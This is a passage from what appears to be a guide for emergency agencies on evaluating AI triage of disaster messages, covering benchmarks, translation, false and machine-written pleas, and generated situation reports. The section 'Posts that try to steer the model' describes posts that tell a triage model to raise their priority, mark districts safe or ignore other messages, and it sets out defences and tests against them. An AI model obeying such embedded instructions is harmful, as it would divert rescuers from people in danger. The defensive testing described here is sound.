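| Collection | Events for training, tuning and testing | BERT | BERT with event words masked | Full redesign | Qwen2.5 (14 billion parameters), instructed |
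|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumAID | 12, 3, 4 | 0.686 | 0.691 | 0.707 | 0.578 |
| CrisisLex | 15, 5, 6 | 0.518 | 0.544 | 0.563 | 0.453 |
| Incident Streams | 16, 8, 9 | 0.504 | 0.527 | 0.541 | 0.266 |

Masking replaces many names, hashtags and numbers with a blank during training so that the classifier can't rely on them. It is simple and achieves about half the gain of the full redesign on two of the three collections. The redesign adds a separate component for each type of disaster and requires knowing the type in advance, which is reasonable for a hurricane but less so for an earthquake that starts fires and breaks a dam.

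The instructed model scored lower than BERT on all three collections, even with one example per category in its prompt. It also took 409 times as long per tweet on HumAID as the redesigned classifier. At this size, the instructed model did not close the gap on new events, even though it had no training disaster to overfit.

These tests contain too few requests for help to establish how many a system would miss. The HumAID test had 387 among 15,384 tweets, and the Incident Streams test had 74 from nine disasters.

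The small number of test disasters also limits the evidence. Suppose a system meets its recall target in all four test disasters. The calculation used earlier for missed messages also works for disasters in which the system fails. A system that failed in half of all disasters would still pass four in a row about 6% of the time, so four passes can't rule out a failure rate of up to 53%. Ten passes lower that limit to 26%. More messages from the same four disasters make each result more reliable but don't lower the limit. These limits also assume that the next disaster is a typical one.

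### Six language models on 19 disasters

Imran, Chen and colleagues (2024) made the most detailed comparison of instructed models across disasters in *Evaluating Robustness of LLMs on Crisis-Related Microblogs*, which appeared at the ACM Web Conference in 2025. They gave the 15,160 test tweets of HumAID, leaving out the category "other relevant information", to three commercial models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o) and three open ones (Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, Llama 3 with 8 billion and Mistral with 7 billion). The tweets came from five earthquakes, seven hurricanes, three wildfires and four floods in 11 countries. They tested each model with instructions alone and then with one, three, five and ten examples per category, except that ten didn't fit into Llama 2's prompt.

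All three GPT models did worst on floods, with F1 scores from 0.55 to 0.70, the highest from GPT-4o with one example per category. On earthquakes they scored from 0.63 to 0.76. The test included only four floods, so the low flood scores may reflect those particular floods more than floods in general. The open models varied even more between events, and a Llama model scored as low as 0.27 on the floods in Sri Lanka. The Dorian classifier had done best on tweets from Sri Lankan floods, though on a simpler task. A disaster that is hard for one system can be easy for another, so an agency can't infer its own system's weaknesses from another system's results.

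Most of the models were weak at classifying requests for help. GPT-4o, given only instructions, put 24% of them under "rescue, volunteering or donation effort", often because it mistook a call for volunteers for a report of volunteering. The exact scores are uncertain because the introduction puts all the GPT models below 0.60 on requests, while the appendix gives GPT-4 and GPT-4o about 0.70. In addition, GPT-4o's nine category scores in the appendix average 0.86, but its overall F1, which should be close to that average, is 0.762.

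Adding examples to the prompt did little to improve overall scores. With ten examples per category instead of none, GPT-4o's score fell from 0.762 to 0.737 and Mistral's from 0.628 to 0.521, while GPT-3.5's rose slightly. According to the appendix, however, the ten examples raised GPT-4o's score on requests from 0.70 to 0.85 and lowered Llama 3's from 0.34 to 0.21. If those figures are even roughly right, an agency that looks only at the average could reject a change that finds more requests. It has to check this urgent category separately for its own model.

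Imran and colleagues also list typos among the models' weaknesses, but their evidence for this is thin. They estimated that each typo lowered GPT-4o's odds of labeling a tweet correctly by about 6%, but the 95% range ran from an 11% fall to a slight rise, so the effect could be zero. At that estimate, three typos would turn an 80% chance of a correct label into 77%. An extra 100 characters had about the same effect, and that result was statistically significant. The models also made more mistakes when a hashtag appeared in the middle of a sentence.

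All six models are now old. The newer tests that come closest to a replication also used small open models. Molek and colleagues confirmed in November 2026 that requests are hard for such models. Seeberger and colleagues got 0.542 from Llama 3 on later HumAID disasters, close to the 0.507 that Imran and colleagues reported with one example per category. Neither test repeats the comparison between floods and earthquakes on a current commercial model. The weakness on floods is therefore a reason to include several floods in a test, but not to expect a 2026 model to fail on them.

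### Translation errors and model errors

The language test by Ticona and Anastasopoulos shows how hard it can be to tell which part of a pipeline has failed. They had ChatGPT write short disaster scenarios, selected 100 of them, and used a small version of Meta's NLLB-200 model to translate them into 29 other languages. Llama 3.2 then rated each scenario on a six-step scale from "Not Urgent" to "Critical".

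Llama 3.2's ratings of a major gas leak in a residential area covered nearly the whole scale, depending on the language. They were "Critical" in English and Indonesian, "High" in Latin American Spanish, "Medium" in Chinese, "Low" in Marathi and "Not Urgent" in Amharic. The English rating isn't always the best one. The model rated a request for help with trimming trees before a storm "High" in English and "Not Urgent" in Chinese, and the Chinese rating seems more sensible.

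The model gave a usable rating for at least 80% of the scenarios in only 14 of the 30 languages, including English. (Ticona and Anastasopoulos gave the total as 32 in a preprint four months earlier.) In the others, it often refused, made something up or answered outside the scale. The 80% threshold counts usable ratings whether or not they were correct. Within the 14 languages, translation tended to raise ratings. Of the scenarios that the model rated "Medium" in English, 51.5% became "High" in translation, which would lengthen the reviewers' queue without necessarily finding more people who need help.

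To see whether translation was to blame, Ticona and Anastasopoulos recruited two native speakers each of Spanish, Greek, Bengali and Hindi. Each speaker rated half the scenarios in English and the other half in their own language, using the same machine translations as the model. Their ratings mostly agreed across languages, and those that differed usually did so by a single step. The translations had kept enough of the meaning for a person to judge urgency, and much of the model's variation in those languages must come from the model itself. But the speakers rated a few scenarios "Critical" in English and "Not Urgent" in translation, which points to some translation errors. Nobody checked the Amharic or Marathi texts, so the gas leak ratings in those languages could be due to the model or the translations.

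Some of the errors may have come from the test set-up. Ticona and Anastasopoulos translated the instructions as well as the scenarios, and their software accepted an answer only if it contained one of the listed labels, so a correct answer worded differently counted as a failure. Llama 3.2 also officially supports only eight languages. A larger current model would probably do better, but an agency would still have to check this for each language it serves.

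An agency can distinguish language errors from misjudgments of the situation by testing the model on 50 to 100 messages written by native speakers. A professional translator and the pipeline's translation software each translate the messages into English, and the model rates each original and both translations. If it rates the professional translation correctly but the machine translation incorrectly, the translation software is causing the error. If it rates both translations incorrectly, it is misjudging the situation. If it gets only the original wrong, its grasp of the language is weak, and translating first would help.

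Translating messages into English first is more likely to work than the gas leak example suggests, because software generally translates into English better than out of it. Ticona and Anastasopoulos also scored translations of COVID-19 texts and treated a score above 40 on their scale as good enough for situational awareness. NLLB-200 scored above 40 for 15 of the 30 languages it translated into English. Those texts were articles and official notices, and messages from frightened people are less tidy, so they may translate less well. Ticona and Anastasopoulos cite a study by Khullar and colleagues in which newer models, including Claude 4.5, judged health messages in South Asian languages less well when people had typed them in Latin letters.

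### Adapting while the disaster is under way

People can also reduce the difference after the disaster has begun, for example by labeling new messages and retraining a classifier on them. Artificial Intelligence for Disaster Response (AIDR), a platform from the Qatar Computing Research Institute, collects posts by keyword and has volunteers label a sample. It trains a classifier on the labeled posts, uses it to sort incoming ones, and retrains it as more labels arrive.

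The rarest category determines how much labeling is needed. If 2% of messages are urgent, volunteers have to label about 2,500 randomly drawn messages to find 50 urgent ones, which takes 14 hours at 20 seconds each. They have to label about 2,500 more to check that the new classifier works. Thirty volunteers could label both sets in just under an hour, or nearly two if two people label every message. If only 0.5% of messages are urgent, all these times are four times as long. Training adds little time, since the volunteers in Türkiye retrained BERT in about three minutes.

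Those are ideal figures, because somebody must first find the volunteers, write the definitions and settle disagreements. In Kerr County, the busiest hour for calls began about two hours after the first calls. A retrained classifier would probably have come too late that night, but it would be useful in a flood that lasts a week, and for needs that appear only in the second week.

Several shortcuts reduce the labelling, but each has a drawback. Volunteers can label the messages that the existing model ranks highest. If a quarter of those are urgent, finding 50 urgent examples takes 200 labels instead of 2,500. But all 50 will resemble pleas that the model could already find, so volunteers still have to label some random messages. *Few-shot tweet detection in emerging disaster events* (2019) proposes that the user collect a few tweets with the event's hashtag, which a model then uses to find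 similar tweets without it. This quickly finds posts about the disaster, though not necessarily the urgent ones.

Labels from earlier disasters require no labelling during a new one, but their usefulness is limited. *CrisisMatch* (2023) trained a classifier on a few labelled earthquake tweets per category, plus unlabelled ones, and tested it on floods. Its average F1 over the categories was 0.326 with five labels per category, 0.450 with ten and 0.478 with twenty. Training on wildfires instead of earthquakes gave 0.376, 0.447 and 0.493. Going from ten labels to twenty helped less than going from five to ten, so a few dozen labels from a different hazard don't replace labels from the right one.

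Gupta, Ativo and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-disaster Domain Adaptation Using Co-training Variants*, studied the more realistic case of moving from an earlier disaster to a later one, with 5 to 50 labelled messages per category. They trained two classifiers on different views of the data, with each supplying provisional labels for the other. With few labels, this approach consistently beat a standard method of adapting to the new event. The best way of choosing the provisional labels depended on the disaster and the number of labels, which makes the choice difficult for a team that has to make it on the first night.

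Meunier and colleagues matched tweets with weather station records and found that a model given both classified urgency better than one given only the text, especially in storms and floods. Weather records presumably add little after an explosion.

With an instructed model, staff can edit the prompt, as one of the teams in Türkiye did. A new sentence, about dialysis for example, may cause the model to miss messages that belong in another category without anyone noticing. Before using a new prompt, staff should run the old and new versions on the same labelled messages, including at least 50 urgent ones that nobody consulted while writing it, and read every message that changed category. This adds perhaps half an hour if the labelled messages already exist. If the new prompt misses urgent messages that the old one found, staff can keep the old prompt and ask about dialysis in a separate one,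 which requires a second model call for each message.

### A test plan to put in the contract

The buyer should first require a written list of every disaster the vendor used for training, choosing prompts or setting thresholds, along with the release date of the underlying model. The buyer then chooses the test disasters and keeps the messages to itself.

| Test | What the agency does | Pass mark |
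|---|---|---|
| New disasters | Runs the frozen system on ten disasters that aren't on the vendor's list, with 60 urgent messages from each. At least two are sudden and three are later than the model's release | 95% recall overall, no more than seven misses in any one disaster, and a workload within the limit for the busiest hour |
| Swapped names | Replaces the place names, storm names and hashtags in 200 of those messages with local ones | No more than four messages move between forwarded and discarded |
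| Languages | Has native speakers write the same 100 urgent messages in each local language, in every script people use | 90% recall in each, and every unusable answer goes to a person |
| Channels | Presents 100 urgent messages as posts, texts and transcribed calls | Recall on each channel is within five points of recall on posts |
| Unforeseen needs | Writes 50 urgent messages that fit no category | The system forwards at least 45 |
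| Adaptation drill | Feeds in a stored disaster in order of arrival and announces a new need halfway through | The new category works within two hours, and recall on the old ones doesn't fall |

The limit of seven misses is a compromise, because a stricter limit would fail more bad systems but also more good ones. A system with a true recall of 95% in every disaster would miss more than seven of 60 messages about 1% of the time, so over ten disasters it has about a 9% chance of wrongly failing at least once. A system with a true recall of only 80% in one disaster would pass there about 7% of the time.

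Swapping the names is the easiest way to check for the #AdaSOS problem, because it changes only the clues to the event in each plea. The new names have to fit the message, since even a good model would make mistakes on a plea about a coastal storm surge in a mountain town.

Labelling is the main expense. At a base rate of 2%, finding 60 urgent messages from each disaster means reading about 3,000, which takes 167 hours for all ten disasters. Neighbouring agencies could share the labelling, because the same messages can test every vendor's system as long as no vendor sees them. A set is no longer a fair test once a vendor has tuned on it, so the agencies should add a new disaster after every season. If the model or prompt changes, the system needs to repeat at least the first test, because the earlier pass was for a different system.

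## Handling false and machine-made reports

A system can pass all of those tests and still send a boat to an empty house, because the tests measure whether it recognises a plea for rescue, and a false plea reads much like a true one. To deal with false reports, an agency has to consider separately whether a message is true, who or what wrote it, and whether it calls for action. Almost any combination of answers is possible, as these invented examples show.

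| Message | Is it true? | Who or what wrote it? | Does it call for action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plea that a Vietnamese speaker translated with a chatbot | Yes | A person and a model | Yes |
| A plea with an address picked at random from a map | No | A person | No, though it seems to |
| A copy of a real plea, posted by an account that wants views | Yes | A person, then a copier | Yes, until a crew reaches the family |
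| A chatbot's accurate summary of an official warning | Yes | A model | No, the agency already knows |

Zhou and Zhan also distinguish whether a report is true from whether a machine wrote it, and they mention victims who use a language model to translate a message or correct its grammar. An agency that blocked all machine-written text would reject the Vietnamese speaker's plea and still accept the random address.

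### False rescue requests after the Noto earthquake

The best estimate of false rescue requests comes from the earthquake on Japan's Noto Peninsula on 1 January 2024. The research institute behind D-SUMM, software that groups damage reports by area, ran it on Japanese posts from the first 24 hours. According to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *2024 White Paper on Information and Communications in Japan*, 1,091 of the 16,739 reports asked for rescue, and the institute estimated that 104 of those requests (9.5%) were false. The same analysis found one false request among 573 after the 2016 Kumamoto earthquake.

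The figure of 104 is an estimate. The institute looked for addresses that don't exist and for pleas that matched published reports of hoaxes. Both checks could miss a hoax that used a real address, and the first could flag a genuine plea with a misspelt street name. D-SUMM also covered only a tenth of Japanese posts on X, so there may have been about 1,000 false pleas in Japanese on X that day. X counted about 21,000 posts with false information related to rescue requests. The white paper doesn't explain that figure, which may cover a longer period and include copies or posts warning about the hoaxes.

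The software also found posts that contradicted 254 of the 1,091 requests. The institute judged only 104 requests false, so a rule that discarded every contradicted request would have discarded at least 150 that the institute had not judged false.

Many of the false requests were copies. *False Information Common in X Posts About Noto Peninsula Earthquake* reports that several accounts posted the same text and that some posts named districts that don't exist. In *令和６年能登半島地震におけるデジタル空間の偽誤情報流通状況の報告*, a University of Tokyo study, Shibuya and Nakazato (2024) searched 2.3 million Japanese posts containing the word "earthquake" from the first three days. Among those with keywords linked to false information, such as #SOS, they looked for similar texts posted by at least ten accounts. They found 3,938 copied posts in 54 patterns, one of which had 1,742 copies. Judging by the language of the profiles,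 91.9% of the copies came from people who don't normally use Japanese.

Money probably explains much of this, because X shares advertising revenue with accounts that attract views, though the pay is poor. The journalist Hori Jun puts it at 10,000 yen for a few million views, according to *Disaster and Disinformation*, a review of his book.

An agency should not ignore foreign accounts that post in Japanese, because some of the pleas they copied contained real addresses. Shibuya and Nakazato think that some people copied them to help. A copy may be the only version that reaches the agency, for instance if the family has deleted the original or its phone has died. Wording is no more reliable for identifying false reports. *Telling Real from Fake in Disaster Times* gives "Help! I'm trapped in my car" as a typical dubious request, but a person trapped in a car might write exactly that.

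Some of the false pleas sent police out. The Japan Times (2024) reported the arrest of a man from Saitama, hundreds of kilometres from Noto, who admitted posting fake requests because he wanted a lot of responses. Police believe he made a dozen posts that day about relatives trapped under a collapsed house, giving an address in the city of Wajima that he had copied from a phone map. Someone outside the region saw the posts and alerted the city government, and police went to the address but found no collapsed house and nobody injured.

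The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Survey Results on Digital Utilization Trends in the 2024 Noto Peninsula Earthquake* (2025) describes similar cases outside Wajima, based on interviews with 57 organisations that had worked on the response. In some of the worst-hit areas, false posts led people to ask local governments to send help, and rescue teams found no one to rescue. The ministry's Japanese account of the same survey, *2024年1月に発生した石川県能登地方の地震におけるデジタル活用動向* (2025), describes many such cases. Neither account counts the trips or the hours lost, so the harm to people who were really trapped is unknown.

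In Wajima, a concerned stranger called the city with the false address from a social media post. A filter on social media posts would not have stopped the call, which would also have looked to city staff like a second source even though the caller knew only what the post had said.

### Fake images after the Nepal floods

Most of the fakes after a more recent disaster were pictures. Within hours of a flash flood in the border region between Nepal and China on 26 August 2026, people were sharing false footage of it. Nicholas checked several examples for the Australian news agency AAP in *Fake flood footage inundates social media after Nepal disaster*. Dozens of accounts had republished one of them, a before-and-after picture of a ruined town. OpenAI's checking tool found an invisible watermark in the picture, which proved that an OpenAI image generator had made it. Google's tool did the same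 for clips of collapsing bridges.

Other posts used real footage of different disasters. One video, with more than 360,000 views, was reversed footage of a 2021 landslide in Atami, Japan. Another showed a 2025 mudslide in India. A watermark check can't catch either clip because no model made them. Nicholas traced the Japanese one with a reverse image search, which looks for earlier copies of a picture. One post paired real video of the landslide with the claim that a US research facility had caused it.

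SBS's *Nepal-Tibet floods* (2026) reports that an AI clip of a bomb falling on a dam dated from May, three months before the flood, and that early copies had an AI watermark. Paula Dootson of Queensland University of Technology told SBS that mislabelled content is the most common type of problem image that response agencies deal with. Old footage has no label to identify it, as AI images sometimes do.

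For triage, a fake picture of an unnamed ruined town matters less than a false address because it gives a crew nowhere to go, though it could inflate a damage estimate if a model describes it in a report. Conspiracy theories matter even less. After an earthquake in Kumamoto in July 2026, a post calling it man-made drew more than two million views in two days, according to Jiji Press' *Expert Warns of Disinformation over Kumamoto Earthquake* (2026). A triage system can set such a post aside without judging whether it is true, because no responder would act on it either way. An agency that measures the problem by the total number of false posts will therefore overestimate it.

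### Whether software can tell who wrote a post

Neither Noto nor Nepal is known to have had a wave of machine-written pleas, and in Noto copied pleas were enough to cause trouble. But a language model could write a thousand pleas in different words, which simple copy detection would miss. Some agencies may therefore want software that detects machine-written text. In September 2026, Zhou and Zhan tested such detectors on disaster posts, using a dataset they call CrisisFake.

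CrisisFake contains 12,000 short texts. Zhou and Zhan began with 3,000 human posts from nine disasters and made three further versions of each.

| Version | How Zhou and Zhan made it | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Kept the post as its author wrote it, with links and user names masked | Human |
| Proofread | Had a model correct only spelling, grammar and punctuation | Human |
| Factual machine text | Had a model extract the facts, then write a new post from those facts alone | Machine |
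| Emotional machine text | Had a model add fear, sadness, anger or hope to the factual machine text | Machine |

One original post said that the number of victims of an earthquake in Mexico had "grown up to 319". The proofread version has "grown to 319". The factual machine-made version says that at least 319 people were killed, and the emotional version puts "A worrying development" before the same sentence.

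Zhou and Zhan tested four kinds of detector. OSM-Det is a classifier trained on social media posts. Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars measure how predictable a text is to a language model, on the theory that machines choose more predictable words. The simplest method is to ask a model whether a person or an AI wrote the post. They ran all of these except OSM-Det with models from several families, which gave 14 set-ups.

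They scored each one by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen machine text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one, with ties counting as half. Suppose three machine texts score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 and two human texts score 0.7 and 0.2. The machine text scores higher in four of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 4/6, or about 0.67. Perfect ranking gives 1, and random scoring gives 0.5 on average.

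The 14 set-ups scored between 0.402 and 0.517, and OSM-Det scored 0.521. A score of 0.402 means the detector rated the human text as more machine-like than the machine text about 60% of the time. Reversing that detector's answers would raise the score only to 0.598, which is still poor.

AUROC averages over all thresholds, but an agency has to pick one that rejects few real pleas. Zhou and Zhan used posts from 42 other disasters to choose thresholds that wrongly flagged no more than 5% of human posts. With those thresholds, the best of the 14 set-ups caught 3.6% of the machine texts in CrisisFake and flagged a larger share of the human ones, 5.5%. OSM-Det caught 10.4% of machine texts and flagged 6.7% of human posts. If an agency used OSM-Det to block messages on the day described earlier, with 500 urgent messages, it would block about 33 real pleas, more than the 25 misses that a 95% recall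 target allows for the whole system.

#### Why retraining seemed to work

Zhou and Zhan then kept OSM-Det's internal representation of each text and trained a new final layer on disaster posts. AUROC rose to 0.817. At the strict threshold, the new version caught 28.1% of machine-written texts and flagged only 1.7% of human ones, on disasters that were not in its training data.

A crude classifier that did not use the wording of posts scored 0.784 at separating original posts from factual machine text, compared with 0.733 for the retrained detector. The classifier used seven features: a stray retweet marker, a user mention, a hashtag, a web link, an em dash, the number of words and the number of characters.

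These features came largely from how Zhou and Zhan built the dataset. For example, the generating model invented user names, and Zhou and Zhan removed the names but left the "RT" in front of them. As a result, 10.8% of the machine texts and none of the human texts had a stray retweet marker. User mentions appeared in 42.8% of original posts and 6.1% of machine texts, and em dashes appeared in 21.3% of the emotional texts but almost nowhere else. A detector that learns these patterns will fail when a hoaxer's software produces different ones.

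Removing the markers, mentions, hashtags, links and dashes from every text and retraining the detector lowered its score on that task from 0.733 to 0.594, eliminating about 60% of its advantage over chance. Some of the remaining advantage may also come from superficial differences, since the cleaned texts still differed in length.

The test used one generator with 7 billion parameters, and a different generator or a stronger detector could give another result. But a better detector wouldn't solve the agency's problem, because even a perfect one would flag true information worded by a model. That includes the factual machine text in CrisisFake and a plea that a victim has translated with a chatbot. Detectors mostly treated the proofread versions like the originals, but those versions had only light corrections, so the result doesn't show how detectors would treat translated pleas. Zhou and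 Zhan conclude that a text-only detector shouldn't act as a gatekeeper, though it might serve as one uncertain signal among several.

### Checking claims against independent data

It is more useful to check whether a claim fits what instruments recorded. *LLM-based uncertainty assessment of social media situational signals for crisis reporting* (Douglas, Delos Reyes and Kitamoto, 2026) does this for six earthquakes between 2014 and 2021, using posts from a collection of more than 200,000. It compares them with data from PAGER, a US Geological Survey system that estimates soon after an earthquake how strong the shaking was, how many people felt it, and the likely deaths and economic losses.

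One system first sorts each post by topic, such as damaged buildings or trapped people. Gemma 2, a small open model, then reads the post with the PAGER estimate for its location, rates the post's plausibility from 1 to 5, and gives its confidence in that rating from 0 to 100. The model does this three times at different levels of randomness, and the software averages the answers. The software then divides the posts into four groups by high or low plausibility and confidence, and writes a separate report for each group. It doesn't delete any posts, so analysts could use the report on plausible, high-confidence posts for a quick briefing and check the others as time allows.

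The accuracy of the scores is still unknown. Douglas and colleagues measured how widely the scores varied and how much the four reports differed, but they didn't check whether the plausible claims were true or ask emergency staff to judge the reports. Wide variation doesn't show that the scores are accurate, because random scores would vary even more. Many of the confidence values were 100, which the researchers attribute to language models' known overconfidence. They say the framework isn't a fact-checking tool.

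The larger danger is that an agency might dismiss a true report because it scored low. Douglas and colleagues use the example of the magnitude 7.7 earthquake in Myanmar in March 2025, which brought down a single high-rise in Bangkok but did little structural damage to the rest of the city. An estimate for the whole region would make a report of the collapse look implausible, and the software would group it with confidently told rumours.

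A rule that drops pleas from places where little damage is predicted can remove real reports and keep false ones, because hoaxers tend to pick places that are already in the news. Suppose an agency receives 110 real pleas and 12 hoaxes after an earthquake. A hundred of the real pleas and all 12 hoaxes give addresses in towns where the estimate predicts heavy damage. The other ten real pleas come from a valley where it predicts almost none. The rule would drop those ten and keep every hoax.

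The estimate also doesn't change as reports come in, because the software uses one version for each event. Ten pleas from a valley that the estimate shows as unharmed are evidence against the estimate, and a person should see them quickly. An agency can use plausibility scores safely if a low score on an urgent claim prompts a check and never gets the claim discarded. Outside data is better at supporting a claim than at refuting it. A river gauge that shows a two-metre rise makes a plea from the bank more believable, but a normal reading doesn't disprove the plea, because the gauge may be upstream of the burst culvert.

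### What to do with a doubtful report

False pleas hardly affect the decision to read a message. If the model gives a plea a 50% chance of being urgent and one plea in ten is false, the chance falls to 45%, still far above the 0.5% at which a message is worth reading. The possibility that a plea is false matters when staff decide whether to send a crew. Between reading the message and making that decision, they can do four things.

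Staff should group duplicates before anything else, because 1,742 copies of a plea need only one check. Software can propose groups by place, phone number and name as well as by wording, which also catches pleas that a model has rephrased. The group should keep every version, since one copy may include a flat number that another leaves out. Staff should be able to split a group, because two families in one apartment block may send almost the same message. The number of copies shouldn't raise a plea's rank, or hoaxers could move up the queue by reposting.

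Staff should next corroborate the plea with a source that didn't get its information from the post. This could be a neighbour who can see the house, a utility map showing a cut power line, or a crew that passed the street an hour ago. The caller in the Wajima case was not such a source. In Haiti, reports of the same neglected district from three phone numbers were good evidence if the senders hadn't copied one another. Staff should also look up the address and, if it doesn't exist, try nearby spellings before marking it as doubtful, because a true message may contain a typing error.

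The most direct check is for staff to phone, text or reply to the sender and ask something that only a person on the spot could easily answer, such as which floor the water has reached. If the sender's phone is low on battery, a text uses less power than a call. If a post is a copy, staff should reply to the earliest version they can find.

A caller's failure to answer a follow-up is weak evidence of a hoax. Suppose that 18 of 20 pleas for help are real, that one in five real callers can't answer because their phone is dead or the network is down, and that nine in ten hoaxers don't answer. About 3.6 real callers and 1.8 hoaxers would then fail to answer, so a caller who doesn't answer is still twice as likely to be real as a hoaxer. An agency that closed all such cases would abandon about four real callers to avoid about two wasted trips.

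Finally, staff rank the cases by the expected harm of ignoring them, using p × m as before, where p is now the chance that the report is true and the need still exists. With the ratios in the earlier flood table, a plea for rescue from a roof with a 10% chance of being true ranks ahead of an insulin request with a 95% chance, although sorting by credibility alone would put the plea last.

A case record should state what staff checked, when, and what they found, for example "no answer at 21:40, address exists, no second source". If it records only "unverified", a later summary may drop the word, and the model may also add errors of its own.

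### How much delay a check adds

Suppose 20 rescue requests are waiting for one boat, and 2 of them are false, roughly the same share as in Noto. Each trip takes 30 minutes. Checking a request takes one dispatcher 5 minutes and always identifies a false one. The table gives the average extra time a real request waits, compared with a queue of only the 18 real requests and no checks.

| Procedure | Extra wait per real case | Wasted trips |
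|---|---|---|
| Send the boat without checking | 30 minutes | 2 |
| Hold the boat while checking each case | 53 minutes | 0 |
| Check the next case while the boat is out | 3 minutes | 0.1 on average |

Without checks, an average real case has one of the two hoaxes ahead of it, so it waits for one wasted trip. If the boat waits for each check, the average real case has 9.5 cases ahead of it, and those checks plus its own take 52.5 minutes, which is longer than the delay the hoaxes cause. If the dispatcher checks reports while the boat is away, only the first trip leaves before its report is checked. That trip has a one in ten chance of being wasted, which adds an average of 3 minutes to everyone else's wait.

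Holding a crew for a check saves time only when the share of false pleas is greater than the length of the check divided by the length of the trip. For a 5-minute check and a 30-minute trip, that threshold is about 17%. The share was 9.5% in Noto and under 0.2% in Kumamoto in 2016, both below the threshold. Many machine-written pleas with invented addresses could push the share well above it. If 100 such pleas joined the 20, about 85% would be false, and a 5-minute check would save more than 25 minutes of travel per plea on average.

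Crews that are idle should usually leave at once, while someone checks the report and turns them back if it proves false. A wasted trip does little harm when a crew is idle, and the roof case leaves only ten minutes to act. If the trip would endanger the crew, as a night crossing of fast water would, a commander may reasonably want the check finished first. Checking also takes staff away from reading new messages, so the roster has to include time for it.

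### Posts that try to steer the model

A language model receives its instructions and the post it is triaging as one stream of text, so it can mistake part of the post for an instruction. McDaniel and colleagues saw this happen by accident with ordinary tweets. Someone could also cause it deliberately by writing a post that tells the model to give it top priority, mark a district as safe, or ignore other messages.

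An agency can limit the damage by restricting what the model can do. It should process each post in a separate call, so that text in one post can't change the rating of another. The software should accept only answers from a fixed list and send anything else to a person. The model that reads public posts shouldn't be able to send crews, close cases or change the prompt. Clearly marking where each post begins and ends also helps, but a determined writer may defeat this safeguard.

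Text that looks like an instruction isn't a reason to discard a post, since a frightened person may well write "mark this as urgent", and a well-meaning friend may add it when copying the post. The system can flag the post and show it to a reviewer in its original form.

To test whether a model follows instructions embedded in messages, staff can take 100 labelled messages, half of them urgent, add a sentence to each requesting the wrong rating, and compare the ratings with and without it. A non-urgent message that moves up wastes a reader's time, but an urgent one that falls below the threshold is a miss and should count against the recall target like any other. Staff should repeat this test along with the others, using sentences the vendor hasn't seen.

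## Checking summaries and situation reports

Staff can handle every message correctly and still mislead responders with a bad summary. A triage mistake usually affects one message, but a mistake in a summary reaches all its readers, most of whom never see the original messages.

### What belongs in a situation report

OCHA's guidance page *Situation Report (Sitrep)* lists the sources a report should use: clusters (groups of organisations that each cover a sector such as food or shelter), aid organisations, donors, government agencies and a database of aid funding, but not social media.

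*Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (Kumar, 2026) gives a more detailed list of the usual contents, with 15 kinds of information drawn from 56 professional reports on Cyclone Idai, which struck southern Africa in 2019. Two concern the report itself: its date and issuing office, and the sources of its claims. The others are casualties and people affected, displacement, health, damage, funding, education, water and sanitation, food, access, coordination, needs and gaps in each sector, the response in each sector, and shelter and household items.

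Agencies also have rules for figures. OCHA's *Humanitarian snapshot quality control checklist*, written for one-page maps with graphics, requires a source for all data and no discrepancy with other recent documents. It ranks government and UN data first, then data from aid organisations, and advises against using news media. *Situational Reports (Sitreps)* (2023), from the UN migration agency IOM, instructs staff to check that the numbers add up and don't contradict the previous report. CARE's *Reporting population data* requires staff to count each person once, however many kinds of help that person receives. If the food and water teams serve the same people, staff report the higher of the two figures, not the sum. They also can't count people they plan to help as people they have already helped. Agencies evidently need these rules because human authors make such mistakes too.

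### How a generated report goes wrong

A generated report can contain a claim that appears in none of its sources, or a true claim with a missing or wrong citation. Seeberger and Riedhammer (2024), in *Multi-Query Focused Disaster Summarization via Instruction-Based Prompting*, examined 59 facts that Llama 2 had drawn from posts and news stories and found that 8% were incorrect, 39% lacked relevant citations and 12% cited the wrong documents. Llama 2 is an old model, but part of the problem was its input. In a third of the 30 prompts they examined, none of the supplied documents helped answer the question.

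Figures can also be wrong even when every one came from a real source. Some were correct when reported but are now out of date. Others count people twice, because a model added two teams' totals and neither team's report showed that they had helped the same people.

A summary creates false certainty when it drops a qualification, such as by turning "maybe 30 hurt" into "30 people were injured". Douglas and colleagues criticise earlier reporting systems for treating every classified post as equally plausible, which lets an anonymous rumour enter a summary with the same weight as an official observation. A checklist of topics won't catch false certainty. For example, none of Kumar's 15 kinds of information covers whether a summary hedges unconfirmed figures.

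An omitted need is the hardest failure to notice, because every sentence in the report may be correct. Needs can be omitted when software groups documents by topic and drops the small groups. In *A Large-Language-Model Framework for Automated Humanitarian Situation Reporting*, Decostanzi, Mejova and Kalimeri (2025) found that SmartBook, an earlier report generator, lost a substantial part of the material because it discarded many groups that contained only two documents. Expert reviewers rated the resulting shorter reports highly for ease of use.

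### Counting useful, repeated and out-of-date facts

CrisisFACTS, a TREC task that ran in 2022 and 2023, measured several of these failures. According to McCreadie and Buntain in *CrisisFACTS*, the task's predecessor, Incident Streams, tested whether systems recognised the type of information in a tweet, but not whether they recognised what people were reporting. It also did not measure repetition.

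*CrisisFACTS 2023* (Buntain, Horne and colleagues, 2023) describes a new task in which each system read one day's posts and news stories about a disaster and produced a ranked list of short facts. Six assessors then marked passages in the pooled lists as useful for filling in the official US incident form, poor (confusing or missing a critical detail), redundant (already covered that day) or lagged (already covered on an earlier day). Of the 20,606 labels, 48% were "useful", 22% "poor", 16% "redundant" and 15% "lagged". Old news can outnumber new information, as it did on the third day of material about the explosion in Beirut, when the assessors marked 154 passages as lagged and 94 as useful.

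The track used these labels to calculate two scores. Comprehensiveness is a form of recall, the share of the day's known worthwhile facts that a system found. Redundancy, despite its name, is a form of precision, so a higher value is better. The best entry, which used GPT-3.5, scored 0.175 for comprehensiveness and 0.536 for redundancy.

The low comprehensiveness partly reflects the rules, since at most 32 facts per system counted each day and some days had hundreds of useful ones. The score is too high in another respect, because the list of known facts came from the systems' own output, so a need that every system missed didn't lower any system's score.

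### Full coverage, few official figures

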